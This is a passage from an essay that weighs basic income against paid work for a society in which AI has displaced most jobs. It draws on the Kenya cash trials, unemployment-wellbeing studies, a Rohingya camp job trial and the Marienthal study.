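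A childless widow in a village cannot count on even a kind neighbour with a basic income to visit her every morning. A public carer has to come, and somebody has to find a replacement if she is ill. Volunteers are also unreliable for repairing a canal that fifty farmers share, because nobody will repair it alone. Vembu's case for paid work is strongest for tasks like these, where the people who need the work done cannot rely on volunteers. For music, worship and looking after one's own children, a basic income would probably do as well, and no official would have to decide whose music deserves a wage.

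### A society where few people have jobs

All these studies took place when most adults were still expected to work, and most were temporary. Even in Kenya, where some payments last twelve years, the results published in 2023 cover only about the first two. Nobody has tested a permanent payment in a country where AI has removed most jobs, so the trials cannot show how people would live there.

Losing a job might hurt less if it happened to nearly everyone. The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their days and incomes barely changed. They no longer felt that they ought to have a job. If society stopped expecting people to work, those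 without a job might feel more like pensioners do.

But the Rohingya camp is a reason not to rely on this. Almost nobody there had regular work, yet a part-time job still left people much better off than cash did. The men had been the breadwinners in Myanmar only two years earlier, so their expectations may not have had time to change. A generation that grew up without jobs might feel differently, but the people who lose their jobs to AI in the next few years will have grown up expecting to work.

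Marienthal in the 1930s is an even closer parallel. About three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. People had more free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, and many gave up clubs and politics. Jahoda and her colleagues had no similar town for comparison, and the families were living on meagre benefits that ran out, so much of the apathy may have come from poverty, which a generous basic income would have removed.

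Hussam and colleagues quote a woman from the original study who said that if she could return to the factory, "it would be the happiest day of my life". She said this was not only for the money but also because she felt barely alive at home. Most women in Marienthal still had homes and children to look after, which is much of what Vembu means by nurture. He would have to offer her more, such as colleagues, a reason to leave the house and a wage.
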